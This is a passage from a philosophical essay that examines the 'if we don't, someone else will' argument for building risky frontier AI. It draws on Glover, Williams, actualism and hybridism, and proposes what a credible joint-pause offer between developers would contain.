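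The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that the dialogue now existed (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to start sharing methods for testing advanced models before release.

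Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Around the same time, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI.

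The warning channel could be valuable, because a state that learns of an accident from its rival is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But it doesn't require either country to slow down, and the understanding on military decisions covers how they use AI without limiting how powerful they make it. The talks therefore don't prove that China would race through any pause, as some American developers predict, or that it would join one, as some critics think. China's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay also proves little, because he was proposing a slowdown that would keep China behind. A government could reject that and still be willing to match a pause that applied equally to both sides.

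## Ask whether doing the harm yourself matters

Suppose a developer could show that its rivals would build risky AI whether or not it did, and that the world would be safer if it built too. It would still be building a system that might kill people. Many of us think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to stop someone else from causing it. If that is right, correctly predicting what rivals will do is not enough to make building permissible.

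Actualists can agree with this, because they can take account of what people would later do and still disagree about what makes one option better than another. Suppose a gang will send a second killer if the first one refuses the job. An actualist accepts that the victim will die either way, but can still hold that the first killer ought to refuse, because it matters who does the killing. Only consequentialists, who think nothing matters except how good the results are, have to deny this.

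The developers' argument assumes both that it doesn't matter what their rivals could do and that it doesn't matter who causes the harm. A developer that cites actualism defends only the first assumption.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). He considers a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons and admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he refused. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a terrible act it wouldn't cover, because there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

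He doesn't conclude that the excuse must fail. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains, Glover is defending consequentialism, so he accepts that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But he thinks acts that seem to make no difference often do make one. The scientist has to compare everything that would follow from taking the job with everything that would follow from refusing it:

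- He might do something more useful elsewhere. The other candidates probably don't choose their work for its social value, so they probably wouldn't.
- If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he makes it slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- He may plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can get away with. But then he would have to deceive people constantly, and he might find it hard to keep this out of the rest of his life. He might also come to despise himself, and Glover thinks people need self-respect to behave well.
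- His choice may start what Glover calls a spiral. When a political party loses votes, for instance, people see less point in voting for it, so it loses more. Refusals could similarly encourage further refusals.

Glover admits that these side effects don't always favour refusing. If the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and is unlikely to find other work, it might be best for him to take the job.

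David Lyons argued that asking the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same adds nothing if we describe the act fully. If every scientist took such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*, it would make no difference. We can get a different answer by leaving other people's conduct out of the description, but Glover warns that acting on it may have much worse results. A state that ignored how other states would react might disarm alone and be destroyed, and strict possibilists about others face the same danger.

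Telling people about the excuse can also do harm. If everyone believed they could do apparently wrong things whenever it made no difference, many would use poor arguments to talk themselves into doing terrible things. Glover considers whether consequentialists should therefore keep quiet about the excuse. Developers can't, because they have to give their reasons in public, where less careful companies can copy them.

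### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which contains the story of Jim and Pedro, also describes George, a new chemistry PhD. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will go on without him, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably speed up the research. The older chemist is offering George the job partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

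Utilitarians tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks they must also find this obvious, whereas he wonders whether it could be right at all. In his view, they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians accept what he calls negative responsibility, which makes me just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I bring about. So the more zealous the other chemist is, the stronger the case for George to spend his working life on weapons he opposes. Williams objects that this attacks George's integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as just one more set of preferences to add up.

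Williams thinks the difference between acting and not acting matters greatly but is too unclear to settle such hard cases, so he bases this on the other person having intentions of his own. If Jim refused to shoot and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. The same reply applies to a developer that says its rivals leave it no alternative, since nobody is making it build.

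The appeal to integrity has been influential, but people have interpreted it in many ways, as Venkatesh notes in a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism against it. It also seems to depend too much on what the agent cares about. The keener chemist has no objection to weapons, so his integrity gives him no reason to refuse to make them. But if making them is wrong, it should be wrong for him too. Similarly, a researcher who has always dreamed of building superintelligence could appeal to integrity to justify building it. The people the weapons would kill may also care more about how soon the weapons are ready than about George's convictions.

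A better explanation of George's reluctance is that he would be helping to make something that kills people. This gives both chemists a reason to refuse, regardless of how either feels. But the reason may not be decisive, since George could reply that he would be helping to delay it.

### A researcher who joined and one who left

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk, moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He doesn't think benefits such as better medicine currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build it instead. He adds that this argument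 has bad versions, such as one from people who just want to be part of the action.

Carlsmith gives two reasons for thinking it permissible to join Anthropic. He believes the company probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models. He also thinks his own work could do good even if Anthropic were harmful overall. But he recognizes that even if his work has good results, it may still be wrong to work for a harmful institution. Here he openly relies on an intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and someone with the opposite intuition has no reason to accept it.

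His job also differs from George's because he was hired to influence how a model behaves, not to make it more powerful. Jacob Coxon's position was closer to George's. At OpenAI and then Anthropic, he worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned and left the industry in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand what is at stake but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He thought trying to solve the safety problem quickly "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

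Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon worried about where competition would lead, and thought people could use excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. He did not claim to have seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to dismiss his reasons as self-interested. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, but acknowledged that they might bias him.

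Coxon's resignation gives some support to Glover's point about side effects. Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, but his post received over 115 million views. Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers then publicly confirmed that developers believe AI could cause human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both stayed, and nobody has shown that any company slowed down as a result. Resignations could also start a spiral in which the most worried people leave and the company becomes less careful.

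Researchers have more options than George seems to. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that Coxon suggested his colleagues use the moment "to call for different conditions". More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed the July letter asking the American government to help make a slowdown possible. A researcher who would be easy to replace alone may be much harder to replace if a whole team agrees to keep working only under the same conditions.

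### How a company differs from George

George replaces the keener chemist by taking the job, but when a careful company builds, its rival usually keeps building too, so there are two dangerous systems instead of one. In the two-developer example, the risk still falls from 14% to 10%, but only on the assumption that the careful company influences its rival for the better or makes discoveries that keep people safe. A company that says "if we don't, someone else will" has to defend this assumption, which George doesn't need. Some replacement does happen, since a company that closed would lose its staff and customers to competitors. Carlsmith therefore warns that anyone who imagines the industry without Anthropic should ask what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead.

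Companies also set precedents. Williams thinks this hardly matters for George, whose choice nobody is watching, but he accepts that people often copy an act even when their own situation is different. A careless company could copy a careful one's argument and falsely claim to be the careful one. Nagel (2021) similarly warns in *War and Massacre*, first published in 1972, that an exceptional measure can seem justified by its results in one conflict and still set a disastrous precedent. The worry applies most to leading developers, because the rest of the industry studies what they do.

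### The lesser evil

People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it can still accept that causing harm is sometimes permissible. A hiker caught in a blizzard, for example, may break into an empty cabin to survive. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. Its two main conditions are that the harm averted is much greater than the harm done, and that there is no less harmful way to avert it. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a defence of the weapons industry, similarly argues that the codes and laws governing arms makers allow limited exceptions.

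A consequentialist needs to know only that 10% is less than 14%. Someone who applies the lesser-evil conditions also has to know how much of the 10% would come from the careful developer's own system. Let *h* be this part, in percentage points. The rival's system then accounts for the other 10 − *h* points, instead of the 14 it would cause alone, so building averts 4 + *h* points of risk from the rival. If the harm averted has to be at least *m* times the harm done, the developer may build only if

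4 + *h* ≥ *m* × *h*

so *h* can be at most 4/(*m* − 1). If the harm averted must be twice the harm done, the developer's own system may add up to four points. If it must be five times as great, the limit is one point. Suppose the two systems are equally dangerous once both exist, with five points each. Building then averts nine points by causing five, which satisfies a consequentialist but not someone who requires a ratio of two to one.

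Nobody has established the right value of *m*, and most people would probably lower it as the stakes rise. But a developer that relies on this justification has to show both that it would improve the total and that its own system would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Whether joint restraint counts as available

The less harmful alternative in the example is for both developers to hold back, which reduces the risk to 2%. The rival could hold back but would not. Whether building satisfies the second condition depends on whether this alternative still counts as available, which actualists and possibilists dispute.

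Actualists and classical possibilists say the rival's restraint isn't one of the developer's options, because the developer can't choose what its rival does. Cases of self-defence support them. If someone attacks you, you may hurt him to protect yourself even though he could stop, because his stopping isn't one of your options. If it were, you could never justify using force against anyone who was free to behave better.

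Possibilists about others can answer that self-defense harms an attacker who could have stopped, whereas building risky AI endangers bystanders. The bystanders can complain that nobody had to put them at risk, and two developers don't answer this complaint by each pointing out that the other refuses to hold back. If each may assume that the other won't hold back, both can claim that the danger they are creating together is necessary.

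In a footnote on this problem, Carlsmith allows that a developer might have reason to follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, but notes that some developers seem determined to keep building whatever the rest do. He also mentions acting on the policy those developers would adopt if they had better values, but finds this less natural. That puts him closer to the actualists. Coxon seems to disagree with him more about the evidence than about ethics. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian report that reproduces most of his resignation post, Coxon says agreements between American developers have become more feasible, though he doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race.

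Counting everything a rival could do as an available alternative would be too strict, because a developer would then have to hold back alone even if it were certain that its rival would refuse. But if the developer could make an offer now that would persuade the rival to hold back too, even an actualist should count joint restraint as available. Williams warns that invented examples arbitrarily cut off alternatives, and says that George's story may be especially open to this objection. A developer that has never made a serious offer may be cutting off its own alternatives in the same way.

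Possibilists and actualists also disagree about alternatives that depend on the developer's own later conduct. For example, a developer might be able to build under outside inspectors but would later dismiss them. A classical possibilist still counts inspected building as an available alternative, while an actualist does not. Someone who cares about not causing harm has good reason to side with the actualist here, because bystanders would face the system the developer actually built.

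### People who never consented

The hostages beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, but the public has never asked anyone to build dangerous AI. A developer could reply that building makes every person safer, because everyone faces a 14% risk if it holds back and a 10% risk if it builds. That makes building more like operating on an unconscious patient who would agree if she could than like killing one person to save five others.

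This is a strong reply if the figures are right. But surgeons rely on what a patient *would* say only when they can't ask her, and companies can ask the public, at least through governments and legislatures. People also disagree about the figures, and each company relies on its own. Someone who would choose a 10% risk over 14% may still object that the developers have left her with only those two options, when they could have offered her 2% by acting together.

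Carlsmith thinks private companies should never be able to endanger all of humanity in this way. Coxon likewise objected to a private company starting such a gamble through its internal messages. If one developer held back alone, that wouldn't fix the problem, because the rival would impose an even larger risk without anyone's consent. The lack of consent is better understood as a reason to require a higher *m* and to prefer any option that gives the public a say, such as supporting a law that could stop every developer.

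### A race the developer helped to start

Williams also warns that examples leave out how people got into their situation. Jim arrived in the town by accident, but a leading AI company worked to reach the frontier. Its products may have attracted investors to the industry and shown competitors what was possible. Carlsmith counts worsening the race among the harms Anthropic does, though he thinks the company probably does more good than harm.

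Suppose the risk of catastrophe would have been 6% if the careful developer had never entered the industry. Its entry frightened a rival into hurrying, so the risk is now 14% if the careful developer drops out and 10% if it keeps building. An actualist can say that the developer ought to keep building now and that it ought never to have entered. If we look only at its latest decision, the developer seems to have reduced the risk by four percentage points, although its whole course of action has increased the risk by four.

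A similar problem arises in American criminal law. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on for their own laws, lets defendants justify some crimes by showing that they avoided a greater evil. But someone who recklessly created the emergency can't use this defence against a charge for which recklessness is enough. That seems a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle what the person should do once the emergency exists. For example, a man who carelessly starts a fire should still break down a neighbour's door to rescue the people inside.

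A company that helped to start the race can't call its rival's 14% entirely someone else's doing. Its role may give it a stronger reason than a bystander has to reduce the danger, which in this example means building. But a company that expected to be able to use this argument later would have less reason to avoid starting a race. Its defence therefore needs the strictest scrutiny when it decides whether to enter the race, or whether to release a system that will make everyone else speed up.

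### When no single developer is needed

Sometimes several developers contribute to a harm that would still happen if any one of them held back. Glover distinguishes two ways this can occur. An election has a sharp threshold, so a single vote makes no difference to the result unless it changes who wins. In a power shortage, each person who leaves a heater on makes the blackout longer, but by too little for anyone to notice.

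Glover argues that tiny harms of the second kind still count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Speeding up AI development is probably similar. If ten companies each shorten the time available for safety research by a month, none of them can say that its month was too small to matter.

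A single catastrophe is more like an election. If two systems share a flaw and either would be enough to cause the disaster, withdrawing one changes nothing. Kagan (2011) suggests that similar cases may trouble even consequentialists, who could otherwise say that following their principle leads to the best result. Parfit's change of mind shows how hard it is to find an answer. He had argued in a book that we make a mistake if we ignore the effects of what we do together, but in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he decided that he had been wrong and that we never need to appeal to those effects.

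The question is easier for people who think it matters who does the harm. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, both are murderers, and neither is excused by the other's shot. Likewise, a developer whose system would cause a catastrophe does something terrible even if another system would have caused it.

Developers should also check whether their own system would add to the risk. Suppose each company's system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two companies the risk is about 9.8%, and with three it is about 14.3%, so the third adds about four and a half points. For the third to add nothing, its system would have to fail only when another one does. Systems built with similar methods may share many flaws, but they are unlikely to share all of them.

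### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

Someone who refuses to build may seem to care more about his own record than about the people at risk. Glover discusses Williams's view under the name "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist who said that a decent person may have to let lies enter the world but should not be the one who brings them in. If a developer refuses to build because of this principle and the risk rises from 10% to 14%, other people face the added risk so that the developer can keep its record clean.

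Williams replies that this charge can't show that refusing is wrong. To accept it, Jim would have to treat his reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, which matters little beside twenty lives. But his reluctance expresses a belief that shooting an innocent man is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. Nagel adds that it makes no sense to say someone is justified in sacrificing their moral integrity, because a justified act would leave it intact. So we first have to decide whether building is wrong, and the developer's concern for its record can't settle this either way.

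The charge still has some force against a developer that agrees with the figures. If it believes that holding back would lead to millions more deaths in expectation, it can't reasonably answer only that it won't be the one to cause them. It needs to explain why causing a smaller risk is worse than allowing a larger one, and that claim becomes harder to believe as the difference between the risks grows. The charge fails when the difference is small or uncertain, because holding back may then not make other people worse off.

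Self-interest is also more often a reason to build than to refuse. Companies make money by building, and researchers earn high salaries and shares. They may also enjoy thinking of themselves as the responsible ones.

Finally, a developer that refuses to build can still do other useful things. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and focus on advocacy and safety research that it shares freely. In the two-developer example, doing this would be safer than building if it lowered the danger posed by the rival from 14% to below 10%. Anyone who accuses a developer of putting its own innocence ahead of other people's safety should first compare building with the most useful thing the developer could do instead.

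## Settle what is still owed if building is permitted

Suppose the careful developer in the two-developer example has shown that its rival will build whatever happens, that its own system would lower the risk of catastrophe from 14% to 10%, and that it can find nothing more useful to do. It is then permitted to build. But the argument assumed that the developer would stay careful and that its rival would refuse to stop. The developer can do a lot to make sure it stays careful, and perhaps something to make its rival willing to stop.

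### Conditional obligations

A man who has been drinking ought not to drive home, but if he is going to drive anyway, he ought to drive slowly. The obligation to drive slowly is conditional, meaning that it concerns what someone ought to do given that something else, often a better act, will not happen. Even if he is in fact going to drive, it doesn't follow that he unconditionally ought to drive slowly, because he ought to leave the car where it is.

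If O(B | A) means that someone ought to do B given A, the mistake is to reason like this:

O(B | A), and A is true, so O(B)

The inference is much safer when nobody can change A. If a surgeon ought to give blood to patients who have lost a lot of it, and her patient already has, then she simply ought to give him blood. Actualists and possibilists can agree that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline if she won't write the review, but disagree about whether she simply ought to decline, because she could still write it.

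"Given that they will build, we ought to build" has the same form, and whether we can drop the condition depends on who "we" are. For a developer that can't influence its rivals, their building is as settled as the patient's loss of blood. But if two developers each say this about the other, they can't conclude that both ought to build, because together they could make the condition false. A government can't treat the condition as settled when it could regulate the companies involved. A developer whose rival might accept an offer to stop shouldn't treat it as settled before making that offer. The conclusion also holds only as long as the condition does, so a prediction that justified building in January may not justify it in June.

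### Ranked obligations

Some philosophers think that people who fail to do the best thing have further obligations about what to do instead. In 1979, Michael McKinsey proposed ranking all the courses of action a person could follow for the rest of her life. Her primary obligation is to follow the best one. If she won't, she also has a secondary obligation to follow the second best, and so on down to the course just above the one she will actually follow.

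The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ben, who has three buttons. The first would kill one person, the second two and the third three. Ben could easily leave them all alone, but he presses the third. He has failed to meet three obligations: to press nothing, to press the first button if he was going to press one, and to press the second if he wasn't going to do either of those. If he had pressed the second button, he would have failed to meet only two. If he had pressed nothing, he would have had no lower-ranked obligations to meet.

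Suppose the careful developer's rival is certain to build. The risk is 10% if the developer builds carefully, 14% if it holds back and 18% if it builds and cuts corners. On McKinsey's view, the developer's primary obligation is to build carefully and its secondary obligation is to hold back. If it builds and cuts corners, it violates both. It can't defend itself by saying that it was supposed to build, because it was supposed to build carefully.

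Holly Goldman's 1978 paper, which led to securitism, describes only two levels of obligation. A person's primary obligation is to follow the best course she could now ensure. Her secondary obligation takes into account her actual character, including what she is going to decide. So even if Professor Procrastinate could get the review written by resolving to write it, she has a secondary obligation to decline if she would accept without meaning to keep her promise. Goldman thinks meeting the secondary obligation is better than meeting neither.

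A company might similarly be able to ensure that it stays careful by giving outside inspectors the power to halt its training runs, although its board will refuse. Its primary obligation is to appoint the inspectors and build, and its secondary obligation is not to build. Building without the inspectors meets neither obligation, even though building is part of the primary one.

These rankings cover only what one agent can do, so neither includes the rival's restraint. But we can rank two developers' joint options in the same way. Developers who fail to hold back together still ought to share safety research and warn each other about accidents if that would lower the risk.

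### Two kinds of "ought"

Timmerman and Cohen defend hybridism in *Moral Obligations*. This is the view that there are two "oughts", one that ignores the agent's predicted failings and one that takes them into account. In their example, a more extreme version of Professor Procrastinate, Professor Smith could agree to review a student's paper and then review it. But if she agreed, she would plagiarise the paper and murder the student to avoid being caught. If she declined, she would plagiarise it and persuade the student to give up philosophy. Nothing she could intend now would lead her to write the review. Hybridists say that in one sense she ought to agree, because she could agree and behave well, and in another sense she ought to decline. In *Actualism and possibilism*, Timmerman and Cohen call these the moral and the practical "ought" respectively.

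They offer two versions of the view. In the first, only the moral "ought" is an obligation, and the practical "ought" is the least wrong thing people can now make sure they do. In the second, both are obligations, but the more demanding one depends on the agent's past. It is what she would now have to do if she had met all her earlier obligations and so had a better character.

The two versions disagree about someone who comes into existence fully grown with a bad character. In the first version, she still ought to do the best she could. In the second, her first obligation makes allowances for her character because she has no past failures. The closest real equivalent is a company founded yesterday by reckless people. An older company can't use this excuse, because it might now be more willing to give up revenue for safety if it had behaved better in the past.

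In *Sweatshops and Free Action*, Timmerman and Zakhem (2020) apply hybridism to business. In their example, Eddie is opening a T-shirt factory. It would be best if he paid his workers a living wage and kept the factory open. But if he paid a living wage, he would resent the lost profit and close the factory after six months, leaving the workers worse off than if he had never hired them. If he paid a low wage, he would keep it open. Timmerman and Zakhem conclude that Eddie acts wrongly if he pays the low wage, and may deserve blame, although this is what he practically ought to do. They add that outsiders shouldn't prevent such a factory from existing if doing so would lead to something worse.

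If a developer would cut corners and could do nothing now to prevent that, hybridists would say that it has a moral obligation to build carefully but practically ought to hold back. On their view, a developer that would stay careful ought to build in both senses, because its rival's restraint isn't one of its own options. Hybridism therefore doesn't support the complaint that the careful developer wrongs people by ignoring what its rival could do.

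But Timmerman and Zakhem say their claims about individuals also apply to groups. If the two developers can have obligations as a group, they are morally obligated to hold back together, though in the practical sense of "ought" they ought to do the best they can now ensure. A critic could then say the industry is acting wrongly without saying that either company ought to stop alone.

One objection is that someone told both "you ought to agree" and "you ought to decline" doesn't know what to do. Timmerman and Cohen reply that the practical "ought" is the one to act on. The moral "ought" explains why Smith can still deserve criticism after following the practical one. If she could now ensure that she would review the paper honestly, the practical "ought" would require that too.

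Hybridism answers what to do today, but it means advising people to do something while also calling it wrong. Hybridists accept this, but many actualists would not. Another risk is that a company will follow the practical advice and forget the obligation it isn't meeting. Hybridism doesn't support this, because the practical advice changes as soon as the company can ensure something better.

### Who is to blame when the predictions are true

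If building is wrong, a good excuse clears the developer of blame but doesn't make building permissible. Suppose building was wrong because a rival would have accepted an offer to stop, which would have been much safer. If the rival had publicly refused three similar offers, the developer could reasonably have thought a fourth was pointless, so building was excusable. If the developer never asked because it didn't want to stop, it is to blame.

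Suppose a company builds only for the money and doesn't care whether its prediction about its rivals is true, but the prediction happens to be true. Building may then be permissible. Some philosophers think people can still deserve blame for permissible acts done for bad reasons, but many disagree.

Actualists seem to have trouble blaming people whose bad character changes what they ought to do. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) start from the plausible principle that someone isn't to blame for an act if it was permissible given her evidence and she did it for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. They describe Tammy, who has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. She could easily not torture it at all. Actualists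 say she ought to torture it now, and if she does so to avoid doing something worse, the principle implies that she isn't to blame.

Timmerman and Swenson suggest two ways out. Actualists could accept a second "ought", which applies to everything Tammy could do over the rest of her life. Never torturing the cat would be better than any other course, so she violates this "ought" and the principle no longer excuses her. Or actualists could trace blame back to earlier choices. Suppose Daisy has promised to go to a relative's birthday party but would rather play golf. She takes a drug that makes her forget the promise, and the next day she plays golf with a clear conscience. She is directly to blame for taking the drug and, many philosophers think, indirectly to blame for missing the party. Tammy may similarly be to blame if she made herself cruel through earlier choices. If she couldn't have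 avoided becoming cruel, actualists who rely on tracing have to excuse her.

Timmerman and Swenson's examples concern people's own later conduct, but tracing also helps with predictions about rivals. Suppose a company spends years telling legislators that a joint pause would be a disaster, and they reject the pause. The company then says it has to build because no joint pause is possible. That may now be true, but the company is in Daisy's position because it helped create the circumstances it uses as its excuse.

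If a catastrophe follows, we can also ask who is to blame for it. Timmerman and Swenson compare two cases in which John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. In the first, sharks he doesn't know about would have killed him before he reached the child. In the second, there are no sharks, but if he had set out, he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. In both cases John is to blame for not trying, but he seems to be to blame for the child's death only in the second. They suggest this is because in the second case he could have saved the child by a series of acts, each of which he ought to have done, on his evidence, when he came to it.

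If a developer never offers to stop, but its rival would have refused anyway, the developer is like John with the sharks. It is to blame for not trying, but perhaps not for the catastrophe. If the rival would have accepted but the developer would then have broken its word, the developer is like John turning back, and can't blame the outcome on its rival.

The hardest case is the one in which each developer would have refused the other's offer. Each can truthfully say that asking would have achieved nothing, and can compare the other to the sharks that would have stopped a rescue. But developers, unlike sharks, are responsible for what they do. Timmerman and Swenson's principle doesn't clear either developer, because it states only one way of being to blame. It seems more reasonable to blame both, even though each was right about what the other would do.

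### The duties that remain

A developer that is permitted to build has to keep to the level of safety it assumed when it argued for building. Suppose it compared a 10% risk with a 14% risk. If it can still make sure that the risk is 10%, even an actualist will say that it ought to, rather than let its standards slip until the risk reaches 13.9%. Timmerman and Zakhem discuss a similar case, in which a man in a boat will rescue a drowning person only for $10,000. The drowning person is better off paying than drowning, but the man could rescue him for free. Before it starts building, the developer should therefore write down the precautions it assumed, so that others can tell if it later drops them.

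The developer should also publish its prediction in enough detail for people to find out whether it was wrong. It should name the competitors that matter, estimate how likely they are to stop if it stops and if it doesn't, and say what evidence would change its mind. It can give confidential information to outside evaluators instead of the public. It needs to set a date for checking the prediction again, because such predictions can go out of date. The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb had been out of date for about two years before they found out.

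Publishing the prediction by itself could make things worse, because it tells competitors that the developer intends to build. So the developer should publish it together with an offer to stop if they stop. Such an offer needs much less confidence in a rival than stopping first does. Suppose the developer keeps building until its rival accepts, and both then hold back. If *a* is the chance that the rival accepts, and if making the offer costs nothing, the risk is

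*a* × 2% + (1 − *a*) × 10% = 10% − 8% × *a*

Even if the offer has only a 10% chance of being accepted, it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.2%. If the developer instead stopped first, and its rival had the same 10% chance of following, the risk would rise to 12.8%. A developer can therefore be wrong not to make an offer even if it is right not to stop alone.

A company that says it can't trust its rivals' promises has a reason to help create ways to check them. It could give evaluators access to its own training records, pay for research on detecting secret training runs, or support a public body that inspects every developer. This is worth doing before anyone has agreed to stop, since rivals are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't check.

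Finally, a developer whose excuse for building is that there is no agreement to stop must not lobby against such an agreement. It may oppose a badly written law, or one that would bind it but not its main competitors, but it should then say what law it would accept. If it objects to every proposal that would stop all the developers at once, it makes it more likely that others will build, as it predicted.

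Governments that let companies build because of a rival state have similar duties. They owe that state an offer. They also can't leave safety in their own country to the companies' goodwill, because they are able to enforce safety themselves.

### What a credible offer contains

"We would stop if everyone else did" commits a company to very little, because there will always be someone somewhere who hasn't stopped. An offer that a competitor could accept needs at least three things:

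- **A trigger.** It names the developers that have to stop and the work that they have to stop doing. It should include only those whose refusal would make stopping more dangerous than building, so that a small laboratory can't block the agreement.
- **A means of checking.** It says who will inspect each company, what they can see, and what counts as a breach.
- **A time limit.** It says how long competitors have to reply, how long the first pause will last, and how a company can leave.

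For example, a company could promise to stop training models above a certain size within 30 days of three named competitors making the same promise. Evaluators with access to all four companies' computing records would report every month. The pause would last six months and be renewable, and any company could leave at once if the evaluators found a breach. If competition law prevents rivals from agreeing to this among themselves, the company could ask its government to authorise the agreement or to pass a law with the same terms.

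The checks don't have to be perfect. If *c* is the chance that a rival that accepts will secretly keep building, the risk is 2% + 12% × *c*. This is below the 10% risk if both build, as long as *c* is less than two thirds. If a rival building alone would create a 30% risk, *c* would have to be below about 29%. The more dangerous a lone rival would be, the better the checks need to be. A short first pause also helps, because it limits how far ahead a cheating rival can get.

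We can compare this standard with two conditional pledges in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises that if it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay until its safeguards are good enough, and that if they are all careful, it will match their safety.

Neither of Anthropic's pledges takes effect simply because competitors stop. The pledge to match their safety depends on how safe their systems are. The pledge to delay could apply if they stopped before building a highly capable model, but stopping would give Anthropic a lead, and it could go ahead once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, while they were still waiting. Anthropic judges whether its evidence about competitors is good enough, so a competitor can't know in advance what would satisfy it. METR's staff inside Anthropic could help confirm that the company was keeping its side of the arrangement. The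 pledges specify when a delay would end, but set no minimum length and no deadline for competitors to respond.

Anthropic wrote these pledges to govern its own safeguards, and they may work well for that. But they don't amount to an offer to stop if others stop, and a company owes that offer if it builds because others will. Anthropic could add such an offer without giving up its objection to pausing alone, because it wouldn't have to stop until the competitors it named had agreed to stop too.
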